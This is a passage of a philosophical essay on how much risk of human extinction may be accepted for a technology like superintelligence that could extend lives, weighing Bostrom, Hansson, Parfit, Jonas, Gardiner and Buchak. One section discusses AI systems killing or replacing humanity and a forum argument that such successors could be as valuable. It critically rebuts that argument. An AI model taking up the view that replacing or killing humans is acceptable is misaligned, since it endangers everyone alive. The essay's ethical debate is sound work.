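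Bostrom argues that counting total lifespans favours speed in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, today's children will live longer than today's old people, and those now around 80 will have the shortest total lives. This depends heavily on future progress. The 80-year-old in the table will reach 89, but the 15-year-old will reach only 80 unless medicine improves. Medicine would have to add more than nine years to the 15-year-old's life before the 80-year-old became the worse off. Bostrom finds the pattern unclear in poor countries because so many infants die there.

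The young have more to lose from a failed launch under the "full cup" view, which holds that a person gains little by living much beyond 70. An 80-year-old has already had a full life, but a failed launch would take from a 15-year-old the 55 years she still needs to have one. Bostrom rejects this view but accepts that it would justify a significantly later launch.

The "fair innings" view in medical ethics is similar but is about fairness. It holds that someone who dies before reaching a normal age has missed out on her fair share of life, so younger patients should get priority for treatment. As Bostrom points out, if it became normal to live to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too. Someone who holds this view could therefore still think that living for centuries would be good for her. She would object to an early launch because she thinks it unfair to risk a teenager's life to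 give an 80-year-old the chance of a second lifetime.

That objection is strong when a slower route would give the teenager nearly the same benefit at less risk. It is weaker if nobody would ever get the longer life without the launch, because then the teenager also gains from launching, as long as the risk is below her own limit.

### Priority before or after the outcome

The prioritarian case for speed has a more basic problem. Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people would fare without the launch. But if the launch fails, the children it kills end up with the shortest lives. A prioritarian who looks at outcomes has to give those deaths extra weight.

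To see how much this matters, suppose the value of a life, for the purpose of giving priority, is the square root of its total length, so that each extra year counts for less in a longer life. For the 80-year-old and the 15-year-old together, the highest acceptable risk falls from 35% to 27% if success adds 20 years, and from 97% to 91% if it gives 1,400. The square root is arbitrary, but any rule that gives more weight to early years lowers the limit, because a failed launch kills the teenager at 15.

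Prioritarians give extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, but they disagree about whether to judge this by people's expected welfare or by how they end up. Ex ante prioritarians, among whom Francis counts David McCarthy, use expected welfare. They can say that a person with two months to live has terrible prospects and therefore deserves priority. But they also have to count the chance of a catastrophe as part of everyone's prospects. If the risk were high enough, launching the technology would make the prospects of the young as bad as those of the dying.

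The case for speed is strongest for people who are both sick and young, such as a 15-year-old with a fatal disease. She has had a short life, has little time left, and will die young whether the launch fails or never happens. Almost every way of setting priorities would give her extra weight. Her situation is also a good reason to look for a cure that doesn't endanger anyone else.

### Would the poor get the treatment?

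Anyone who argues for speed on behalf of the poor assumes that the poor would share in the benefits. Bostrom says that the citizens of a country that leads in developing the technology might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper, even though his prioritarian argument depends on the answers.

Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years of life in rich countries, but each person in poor countries has only a 10% chance of getting the treatment. A rich woman with 40 years left has a break-even risk of 33%. A poor man with 30 years left can expect 32 years on average after a safe launch, so his break-even risk is about 6%. He would accept a higher risk than she would if everyone got the treatment, because he has less to lose, but he should accept a much lower risk when access is unequal. With unequal access, a prioritarian who gives his interests extra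 weight would favour waiting.

Getting the treatment late is much better than never getting it, at least if the treatment is very good. Suppose success gives rich people 1,400 years at once, but the treatment takes another 20 years to reach the poor. If the death rate is constant, as Bostrom assumes, a poor man with 30 years left has about an even chance of living to receive it. His break-even risk is still about 96%, compared with 98% if he could have it immediately. If he had no chance of ever getting it, and the launch did nothing else for him, his break-even risk would be zero.

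A developer who says she is hurrying for the sake of the poor should be able to explain how they will get the treatment. A binding promise to provide it everywhere would be good evidence that she is sincere. If she plans to sell it to whoever can pay, she may be asking the world's poorest people to risk their lives for the benefit of the richest.

### A fair exchange of risks

In a chapter of *The Ethics of Risk* on what he calls fair exchanges of risk, Sven Ove Hansson offers a rule that applies to each person separately. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk. This right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. It isn't enough for the total benefits to exceed the total risks, because the benefits may all go to somebody else.

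Driving shows how people can fairly impose risks on one another. Each driver endangers the others, but each can also drive to work and buy food that was delivered by road. A pedestrian who never drives still benefits from ambulances. If some people drove and others only faced the risk of being run over, the system would be unfair, even if the drivers gained more than the others lost.

The private-gain device fails this test at any risk above zero, because the stranger gets nothing in return. The user could try to make the arrangement mutual by agreeing that everyone may have a similar device. But with 8 billion devices in use, each could have no more than about a 1 in 800 billion chance of killing everyone if the combined risk were to stay at 1%. If each had a one-in-a-billion chance, humanity would almost certainly die.

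The shared-gain device can pass only if every person exposed to the risk is better off with it, so the limit is the lowest break-even risk among them. If success adds 20 years for everyone in the age table, the limit is 24%, which is the 15-year-old's break-even risk. Including the poor man with a 10% chance of treatment lowers the limit to about 6%. Someone who sincerely believes that years beyond 70 are worthless to her, and who expects to reach 70 anyway, may have a break-even risk of zero.

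If her limit binds everyone, she has something close to a veto under Hansson's test, and he has pointed out the drawbacks of such a veto. But his requirement applies to a whole system of risks, so she might still be better off overall because other people's projects benefit her. Considering the whole system makes the test more workable but less precise. A developer shouldn't be able to pass it by citing roads and hospitals that people would have had anyway.

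An exchange can leave someone slightly better off and still be unfair. Suppose success would give the user's friends 1,400 years and everyone else six extra months. At a 1% risk, a stranger with 40 years left would gain about a month of expected life, so the launch would benefit him. But he would be taking the same risk as the user's friends for a tiny share of the benefit, and he could reasonably demand better terms.

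Hansson's test is useful because it prevents a developer from using the total gain to hide the people who lose. Like ex ante contractualism, it takes less account of how many people are at risk. If the private-gain device had a 1 in 8 million chance of killing everyone, each stranger would lose less than three minutes of expected life, and a very small benefit would make up for that. The expected number of deaths would still be 1,000. A developer would have to show both that the exchange was good for each person and that the number of lives at stake was not too high.

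She would also have to settle the terms before the launch, while she may still need other people's support and they can ask for a fair share in return. Once the device has worked, they have already taken the risk, and she has much less reason to offer them anything.

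## What is owed to people not yet born

People not yet born can't bargain with the device user or vote against her. If the device fails, they will never exist.

A dangerous technology might leave future generations a worse world, for example one with poisoned farmland or an engineered virus that never goes away. Or it might kill everyone now alive, so that nobody is born afterwards. It is hard to name a victim in either case, even though both look like wrongs to future generations.

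### A damaged world and an empty one

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must choose between conserving its natural resources and using them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse for a long time after that. Suppose it does, and three centuries later a woman called Maya grows up in the resulting poverty, with a life that is hard but worth living.

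Maya can't complain that the community's choice to deplete its resources left her worse off, even though it seems obvious that the community wronged her. The choice also affected where people lived, what work they did and whom they met, and every child comes from one particular egg and sperm. If the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been alive three centuries later, and Maya would never have existed.

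Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It poses a difficulty for contractualism and any other view on which an act is wrong only if someone has a complaint against it. A stranger alive today can complain that the private-gain device takes 146 days from him, but Maya has no such loss to complain of.

The problem mainly affects large choices whose effects have time to change who is born. A ten-year-old who catches an escaped virus has an ordinary complaint, since she existed before the escape. Some philosophers also think a person can have a complaint about the act that brought her into existence. If a couple conceive a child only because a slaveholder has paid them for one, they wrong that child, even if she is glad to be alive.

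Parfit responded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people have worse lives is worse, even if the two outcomes contain different people. That gives the community a good reason to conserve its resources, though it does not owe this to Maya in particular.

This comparison doesn't work for extinction, because one of the two groups is empty. Parfit nevertheless thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors can rebuild, and a damaged world may recover in a few centuries. Maya, who lives in the damaged world, knows what its poverty is like, but after extinction nobody experiences the loss of the future. Anyone who thinks that loss matters has to explain how it can matter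 without a victim.

### What a year's delay costs

How long people should wait for a safer launch depends heavily on what is owed to people not yet born. If only people now alive count, and a successful launch would prevent all of the roughly 62 million ordinary deaths each year, a year's delay lets 0.78% of the world's population die. The delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

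This slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because the launch would have saved those people only if it had worked. If the risk is 50%, each of them had an even chance of dying in the launch anyway, so the delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points. The loss from waiting is therefore largest when the technology is nearly safe.

By the same arithmetic, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 15 months.

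Bostrom got a very different answer in 2003, when he took the impersonal view. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would remove entirely. There is still a reason for haste on this view. If humanity could settle the stars in our supercluster of galaxies, he estimated, each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives, even if all of them were ordinary biological ones.

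The arithmetic is right. If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of its total value, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. If the future lasts several billion years, that increase in risk is equivalent to a delay several times as long.

However, the calculation assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the delay. Binder's model put the danger from other causes at 0.1% a year. If a successful launch would end those dangers, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point to the risk of extinction. A one-point improvement in the chance of a successful launch therefore justifies a delay of about ten years. That is a million times shorter than Bostrom's figure, but still much longer than 15 months.

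In the worked example, counting only the living meant waiting nearly 18 years, until the risk was about 7.75%. With Binder's figure, humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of about 38 years, when the risk is just under 1%. Waiting the extra 20 years for the sake of people who don't exist yet would be a large sacrifice for the living, because more than 1.2 billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time, while the expected deaths from the launch would fall by only about 540 million.

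Bostrom noticed this conflict in 2003. He wrote that someone who cares mainly about people now alive has to balance safety against speed, because those people must survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper works out in detail one side of the comparison he made then. Häggström says the paper came as a bit of a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, but it is less of a reversal than that suggests.

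Many people would give possible future lives some weight, but less than actual ones. Bostrom has estimated, on what Häggström calls conservative assumptions, that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. The table uses that number and ignores other dangers. It assumes that 62 million people die in each year of the delay and that each of those deaths counts fully.

| Weight given to a possible future life | Delay worth accepting to cut the risk by one percentage point |
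|---|---|
| None | 15 months |
| One millionth of an existing life | Nearly 3 years |
| One thousandth | 1,600 years |
| Equal | 1.6 million years |

The last figure is lower than Bostrom's 10 million years because it measures the harm of delay in deaths rather than lost time. But even with a weight of one thousandth, any delay that people are likely to consider is worthwhile if it really reduces the risk by a percentage point.

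Häggström calculates that an AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone carries 10 billion expected deaths if future people count, compared with 8,000 if they don't. Numbers this large make some people suspicious of the method. Häggström sees a lot of merit in longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, but he has come to see it as an impractical detour in arguing about AI. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when an AI threatens to kill his readers and everyone they love by 2030.

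He is right when the risk is high. A 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths, which is reason enough to object without mentioning future generations. But at a risk of one in a million, the shared-gain device is an excellent bet for nearly everyone alive, because its 8,000 expected deaths are fewer than the deaths from ordinary causes in an hour and a half.

A utilitarian would still advise waiting if another year could halve the risk. The delay would lose 62 million present lives, but halving the risk would save 5 billion on average, nearly all of them future lives. Someone who counts only people alive today would advise going ahead.

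### A child and a grandchild

People may care about two or three descendants even if they never think about quadrillions. Suppose a woman with 40 years left expects to have a child and later a grandchild, who would each live 80 years without the technology. She values a year of their lives as much as a year of her own. If the shared-gain device works, it gives each of them 1,400 years. If it fails, neither will be born. Her break-even risk depends on what happens if she leaves the device switched off.

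| Whose years she counts | No safer launch ever comes | A safe launch comes after her death |
|---|---|---|
| Her own | 97% | 97% |
| Her own and her child's | 96% | 49% |
| Her own, her child's and her grandchild's | 95% | 32% |

If this is humanity's only chance of a longer life, her descendants need the device almost as much as she does, so counting them changes little. If a safe launch will come later, they will get their 1,400 years anyway, and the device only puts those years at risk. Likewise, counting future people in general favours caution mainly because they can wait for a safer technology, while people alive today can't.

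*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes descendants as a hedge against a person's own death, but not against extinction. In its economic model, a selfish person discounts the future at a rate equal to her yearly chance of dying plus humanity's yearly chance of extinction. A family whose births replace its deaths discounts only for extinction. If the yearly chance is 2.5% for her own death and 0.1% for extinction, a benefit a century away keeps about 7% of its value for the selfish person and 90% for the family.

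Growiec and Prettner conclude that a family has less reason to invest in preventing a catastrophe if it learns that the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 0.1%, because the same benefit then keeps only 13% of its value for the family. This is plausible for projects that take decades to produce benefits while the danger continues. It applies much less to a single launch, because refusing a dangerous launch protects the whole family line at once.

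*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the benefits of faster science, which makes people healthier and richer, with the danger that it may let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy finds that if extinction were impossible, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of people a year, or 12 million at today's population. He relies on forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks. Half were specialists and half were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups' forecasts imply fewer deaths than that threshold.

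The possibility of extinction makes the case less clear. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of present social welfare. Under the specialists' forecasts, one version of his model implies that science shouldn't be sped up if the future is worth more than 100 of these years. Reaching that threshold doesn't require much concern for posterity. If a woman's daughter is born this year and at 30 has a child who lives to 80, that grandchild will die 110 years from now. Someone who cares equally about every year of society's existence until then, and expects those years to be as good as this one, already values the future at more than 100 years.

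The superforecasters put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times lower. By proportion, the future would have to be worth at least 14,000 years of present welfare, or several hundred generations. Clancy leans towards their forecasts. Two people who care equally about their grandchildren could reach opposite conclusions because they trust different forecasters.

### Does never being born wrong anyone?

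Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks that quadrillions of possible people add nothing to the case against extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she lists four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two.

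Contractualists count only personal reasons, and someone who never exists has none, because she has no life that could go badly. Civilisation may be valuable, but it isn't a person, so it has no personal reasons either. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered because of it, contractualists would find it hard to say what was wrong with humanity's end.

The device is different because it kills 8 billion people who didn't agree to die. Finneron-Burns's view condemns that for the ordinary reason that it takes their lives. But on this view, using the device would be no worse than using it on a world where everybody was already infertile.

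Other philosophers reply that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to exist. They are right that Finneron-Burns reaches her conclusion by separately assuming that nobody can be harmed by never existing, but that assumption is hard to give up. If possible people could complain about not existing, a couple who stopped at two children would have to justify that decision to a third child who was never born.

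If missed births count as a loss, the shared-gain device would, oddly, cause a loss even if it worked. A steady population of 8 billion has about 100 million births a year if people live 80 years, but fewer than 6 million if they live 1,400 years. Over 1,400 years, that difference adds up to more than 130 billion births. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible because so many people miss their chance to live should presumably regret this too. A utilitarian can avoid the problem by counting years of life instead, since the same number of people are alive at any time in both cases.

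Many people find it intuitive that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. The economist and philosopher John Broome objects that such neutrality is "greedy", meaning that it can cancel out something bad that accompanies it. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is bad, and prevent quadrillions of births, which is supposedly neutral. If "neutral" means that we can't rank worlds with such different populations, we can't say that extinction is worse than survival, despite the deaths. Contractualists avoid this objection because they compare people's complaints and don't need to rank whole worlds.

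### Other reasons to want humanity to survive

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference survival makes seems to be that other people will outlive them. A person can care about that without counting how many people might live in the future.

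Samuel Scheffler, who defends a prerogative to favour one's own interests, has also argued that those interests depend on people who come later. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. In one of his thought experiments, you live out your natural life, but the Earth is destroyed 30 days after you die. In another, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no one is born to replace them. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the people in the novel lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food and art.

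Scheffler conjectures that real people would react similarly. A cancer researcher might see little point in work that would take 50 years to help anyone. In a passage quoted by NYU Law (2012), he writes that without the expectation that others will follow us, our sense of what is important is "destabilized and begins to erode". Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* reports his conclusion that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, since we all know we will die and still find things worth doing.

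Scheffler's evidence is a novel and our guesses about how we would react, so it can't show how many people would despair. Some might find enough to enjoy in friendship, music and other things that need no successors. Someone with 1,400 years ahead of her might finish her cancer research herself. If the device fails, it kills everyone at once, so nobody has time to despair. Scheffler's argument applies better to people who spend decades waiting for a launch they expect to fail.

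Samuel Scheffler's 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* gives four kinds of reasons to care about the people who come after us. We have an interest in them because they give our projects a point, we love humanity, we value things such as singing and friendship that would vanish with it, and we and our successors depend on each other. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, who reviewed the book, thinks it would be grotesque to protect quadrillions of people mainly because doing so makes our own lives feel more worthwhile. Scheffler rejects that reading and says future people matter to us for more than our own interest. Greaves replies that his account then either describes what we already care about or relies on the fact that future people matter.

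Her dilemma is a fair criticism of Scheffler's claim to have found a distinctly non-utilitarian approach. But a description of what people care about is still useful here. If billions of living people want humanity to continue, a gambler who risks their lives also risks something else they value. That gives the living a further complaint, which even someone who gives no weight to possible people can recognise.

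In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. He contrasts this with the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Someone who values blue whales wants the species to survive, but doesn't need there to be as many whales as possible.

Frick's view gives a reason to avoid extinction without relying on Bostrom's enormous numbers. It also implies that little is lost by delay, because humanity is no less valuable if it reaches the stars a century later. But we can't use it to decide how many people alive today should die of old age to reduce the risk by a percentage point, because the value Frick describes isn't a number of lives that we can compare with 62 million.

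It is also unclear what has to survive. Frick imagines human generations that follow one another without learning that earlier ones existed. The species would continue, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns objects that this makes humanity seem like a corporate entity, separate from the people who belong to it. Her objection is strongest if we are asked to sacrifice actual people for such an entity, and weaker if humanity means a shared history of languages, arts and institutions, which people often value and try to pass on.

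These reasons need not last forever. Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations, and that impartial reasons may eventually favour ending it. That conflict between attachments and impartial reasons is far in the future and gives nobody a reason to risk ending humanity now.

### If the successors are machines

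A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the usual utilitarian case for delaying AI has a gap. According to that case, extinction would destroy nearly all future value and delay would make it less likely, so delay is worth almost any loss to the living. This reasoning works for an asteroid, which leaves nothing behind. But AI systems that killed or replaced humans might build a civilisation of their own, with vast numbers of minds whose lives were worth living. Utilitarians count welfare wherever it occurs, so the writer suspects that people who treat this outcome as the loss of everything are favouring their own species.

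The writer compares the change to one generation replacing another. The writer accepts that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but says faster development may be in their interests, since AI could extend their lives. For someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%, the writer thinks faster development is the more pragmatic personal choice.

One reader replied that the writer had given no evidence for comparing an AI civilisation's value with a human one's, and couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. The writer answered that, given the uncertainty, an AI civilisation could also be much more valuable. Another reader argued that AIs probably won't care about the many things humans care about, so the universe would be worse by our standards. The writer asked whose standards those were, since people disagree with one another too.

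The forum writer is right that a utilitarian can't ignore the welfare of machines, but this weakens the case for delay much less than it seems to. If the AI future would be half as valuable as the human one, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 5 million years instead of 10 million. If it would be 99.9% as valuable, the figure is still 10,000 years. The argument matters in practice only if we expect the AI future to be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better.

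Uncertainty about the value of AIs' lives is a reason to wait, because humanity can choose to make successors later but can't undo its own replacement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AIs' lives would be worth twice as much as human lives, and a 50% chance that they would be worth nothing, perhaps because the AIs aren't conscious. On average, their future is as valuable as ours. But if people wait until they know which is true, they can create such minds only if that would be an improvement, which raises the expected value by 50%.

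The comparison with generations ignores how the change happens, since children don't usually kill their parents to take their place. If AIs killed 8 billion people, the victims would still have a complaint, however good the lives that followed. Bioethics Today reports that Scheffler imagines an infertile world with caregiver robots and doubts that the robots would console us. Frick's forgetful generations continue the human species but lose its history. Machines might preserve that history after the species is gone, so someone who loves humanity for its history might see some value in them, as long as they didn't take over by killing everyone.

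### Speaking for people who can't be asked

If future people have interests that count, somebody has to represent those interests in the decision. A few governments have appointed officials to do this. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews what they do but can't veto their decisions. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse five years later.

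A representative like this can do a reasonable job for people who will live in a damaged world, even without knowing who they will be. Under almost any policy that doesn't lead to extinction, people will be alive in 2150, and they will want clean water and a climate in which crops grow. She can speak for them in the way that a trustee can look after money for a family's future grandchildren.

People who may never exist are harder to represent. If their advocate may argue that they have a claim to exist, she will seem to have a case against every policy that lowers the birth rate. Without that argument, she has no one to represent in the most important decision, whether to risk human extinction. One solution is to limit her to representing the people who will exist if humanity survives and objecting to anything that would prevent its survival.

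She also shouldn't have one vote for each client. With 10 quadrillion future people, she would outvote the living by more than a million to one, and her clients' interests would often conflict with theirs. Suppose that, in the worked example, she represents someone who will be born in 50 years. Leaving other dangers aside, her client loses nothing if everyone waits until he is born, when the risk is about 0.26%. But some 3.1 billion people would have died of ordinary causes by then, so a 40-year-old could reasonably object to giving her a veto.

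An advocate for people not yet born could be given the power to order limited delays, a more modest measure than the ban on wagering humanity that the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed. She could delay a launch for a year if independent experts expected that year to reduce the risk by a stated amount, and she would need new evidence to extend the delay. People alive today would still have to decide how large that amount should be. If they count only themselves, it is about 0.8 percentage points, and it shrinks as they give more weight to people not yet born.

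Anyone who represents people not yet born would have to be independent of the developer. The developer may sincerely believe that future generations will thank her, but they cannot contradict her now, and if she is wrong and the technology kills everyone, they will never exist.

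## Whether everyone's life may ever be staked

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born American philosopher, wanted a much stricter rule than a power to order delays. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, he argues that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence at any odds. Sève (1990), in *Hans Jonas et l'éthique de la responsabilité*, gives an account of the argument that we can set out in five steps:

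1. Every large wager stakes other people's interests as well as the gambler's, because all action affects others.
2. This is acceptable up to a point, but nobody may stake everything other people have, least of all their lives, to improve their situation.
3. A gambler may stake everything they have to save them from a supreme evil.
4. The great gambles of technology aim at improvement, so the exception doesn't cover them.
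5. Humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, so its existence may never be the stake.

The second and third steps treat gains and losses differently because, Jonas argues, people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. Sève writes that the exception can justify certain wars. A passage of the German text, which Gabriel (2018) reprints in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, adds the condition that the gamble must be in the interest of the people whose interests are staked. The private-gain device fails this condition because it doesn't save the strangers from anything. The shared-gain device might meet it if death from ageing is a supreme evil.

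### Is ageing a supreme evil?

Jonas thinks technology's great gambles are unjustified because people take them to keep improving on what they already have, not to rescue what exists or to remove something unbearable. Bostrom's surgery comparison challenges this view, because if everyone alive is like a patient with a fatal disease, using the shared-gain device is an attempt at rescue.

Suppose a virus had infected everybody on Earth and would kill each person after 40 years on average. People could still have children, but the children would be infected too. Most of us would call the virus a terrible evil and a cure a rescue, though ageing does roughly the same thing. A cure would be no less a rescue if people had always lived with the virus. People lived with smallpox for thousands of years, and eradicating it did more than improve already comfortable lives.

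Now suppose the virus also made everyone infertile. Humanity would end within a lifetime unless somebody found a cure, and a treatment with a 50% chance of killing everyone at once might be worth trying. With the first virus, the same treatment would risk a human future that was otherwise safe. Ageing is like the first virus. It eventually kills each person, but it doesn't threaten humanity, because new people are born.

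Ageing is therefore bad enough to make the fourth step doubtful, at least for a technology that would cure it. But we can't work out how much risk a cure would justify just by classing ageing as a supreme evil. Many people would accept a 1% risk to be rid of the first virus but refuse a 50% risk, and the third step doesn't include a figure.

In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), Jonas argued that death is not simply an evil, because it makes room for newcomers who see the world with fresh eyes. Sève explains that he also feared technology's successes at least as much as its failures. His ban covers the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence, and he might have seen a world of people who lived 1,400 years and had few children as a loss of that essence. This part of the ban is much harder to apply, because people disagree about what is essential to being human, and a person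 dying at 50 could fairly deny that her death is essential to anything.

If ageing counts as a supreme evil, the case against the shared-gain device rests on the fifth step.

### From a duty to exist to a ban

Jonas derives the duty to exist from a theory of nature. According to Young's *Hans Jonas*, he thinks nature has a kind of "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life, and that this is good in itself. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, objects that Jonas assumes such a rational metaphysics is possible but doesn't really establish it.

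Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, also finds Jonas's argument untenable but defends the duty differently. Tiarsmith argues that if any moral principle is objectively binding, people also have a duty to preserve whatever the principle needs in order to apply, including human beings. This doesn't seem to follow, because the duty to keep promises binds everyone who makes a promise but doesn't require anyone to make sure that people go on making them. Reasons for wanting humanity to survive that don't depend on Jonas's metaphysics, such as the value people place on humanity's history and projects, are a better foundation for the duty.

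Even a firm duty to preserve humanity doesn't by itself rule out gambling with its existence. A father with a duty to keep his sick daughter alive is still allowed to drive her to hospital, although they might crash on the way. He has to compare the danger of driving with the danger of staying at home.

Jonas resists this kind of comparison. He holds that the mere possibility of destroying humanity is enough to rule out a technology, even if a good outcome is more likely. Bertrand contrasts this with the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which a government may act against a serious threat before the science is certain but should revise its measures as evidence improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, so his prohibition doesn't depend on better evidence.

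*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017, workshop draft) uses a medical example to show why the most likely outcome can be a bad guide to action. A doctor can treat a patient's acne with a drug that will relieve it, or with one that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing him. The second drug will probably turn out better, but she should prescribe the first. The example is a good argument against ignoring unlikely disasters, but a weaker one for Jonas's ban, because curing acne is a much smaller benefit than gaining 1,360 extra years.

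### When refusing is also a gamble

The main objection to an absolute ban is that refusing a technology might also lead to extinction. A world without advanced AI might fail to stop an engineered plague. Rendall mentions a similar example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts to greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power, and a nuclear war follows. That is unlikely but possible, so if Jonas's rule forbids any action that could possibly lead to extinction, it forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

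The rule would also bring back the paralysis problem. Häggström guesses that even crossing a street has more than a 1 in 10^30 chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War.

Jonas partly anticipated this. He asked people to give priority to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, which he distinguished from "mere fearful fantasies". Rendall builds on this by treating the ban as a practical rule. People who calculate each case separately might take such gambles too lightly, so they will do better over time if they always refuse them. The rule works only if it is limited to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change, where there is good reason to think acting is more dangerous than abstaining.

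This makes the ban workable, but it also turns the ban into a rule that people adopt because it gives good results. Such a rule has to allow exceptions when a gamble clearly lowers the total risk. If astronomers found that an asteroid would destroy the Earth next year, and the only way to deflect it had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the ban should not stop anyone from trying, because everyone's life would already be at stake.

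Superintelligence is harder to classify. In Binder's model, the other dangers to humanity add up to 0.1% a year, or nearly 4% over 40 years. If a launch with a 1% risk would end those dangers, Rendall's version of the rule might favour launching. But people would first have to ask whether waiting a few years would lower the launch risk by more than 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

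In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under certain conditions. Applying maximin everywhere would be absurd. A woman who did so would never fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash. Gardiner takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic.

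The device has a stated probability, so strictly the rule does not apply to it. A real launch of superintelligence would plausibly meet the first condition, since experts' estimates of the risk range from very low to 80%. It would also meet the third, because hardly anyone could accept the death of everyone.

Whether people meet the second condition depends on the prize. If a launch offered only wealth, comfortable people would come close to meeting it, because in Jones's model even unlimited consumption was worth only about 8% of a life to them. People who held the "full cup" view and expected to reach 70 anyway would also meet it. But most people with 40 years left who value later years at all would care a good deal about gaining another 1,360. Gardiner's rule is therefore a strong objection to gambling with everyone's life for abundance, but it gives much less clear guidance about gambling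 for longer life.

Maximin also has trouble when caution is dangerous. If humanity could die out whether or not anyone launches, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Gardiner can reply that only realistic threats count. But to decide whether a plague or an asteroid is a realistic threat, people need a rough idea of its probability, which they are assumed to lack.

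### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the probabilities but lets people give more weight to bad outcomes than expected value does. For a bet with two outcomes, her formula is

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where q is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) equals q, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(q) is q², a 50% chance of the better outcome counts as only 25%, and the worse outcome gets the rest of the weight.

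This caution is separate from the belief that extra years or dollars are worth less to someone who already has many. A person might think the thousandth year of life is as good as the tenth and still dislike gambling to get it.

The table applies four versions of r to someone who has 40 years left to live and would get 1,400 if the device worked. It counts every year equally. The last column shows how much an even chance of winning $100 would be worth to her if she valued every dollar equally.

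| r(q) | Weight given to a 1% risk of death | Break-even risk | Value of an even chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1% | 97% | $50 |
| q² | 2% | 83% | $25 |
| q^10 | 10% | 30% | 10 cents |
| q^100 | 63% | 3.5% | Almost nothing |

Unless it is extreme, caution does little to lower the risk of death that a person would accept. Someone who would sell a 50% chance of $100 for $25 is already very cautious, but she would still accept an 83% risk of immediate death. For caution alone to lower that limit to a few percent, she would have to be so cautious that she would refuse almost any other gamble. She might instead be especially cautious only about small risks of disaster, but then she would need a reason to treat them differently.

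Buchak's theory is more helpful on whose attitude to risk to use. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) argues that when people decide for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Parents and doctors often do this. A developer who enjoys taking chances therefore shouldn't apply her own r to 8 billion strangers. If the most cautious reasonable attitude were q^10, she would have to stop at a 30% risk, even though each stranger would gain on average at any risk below 97%.

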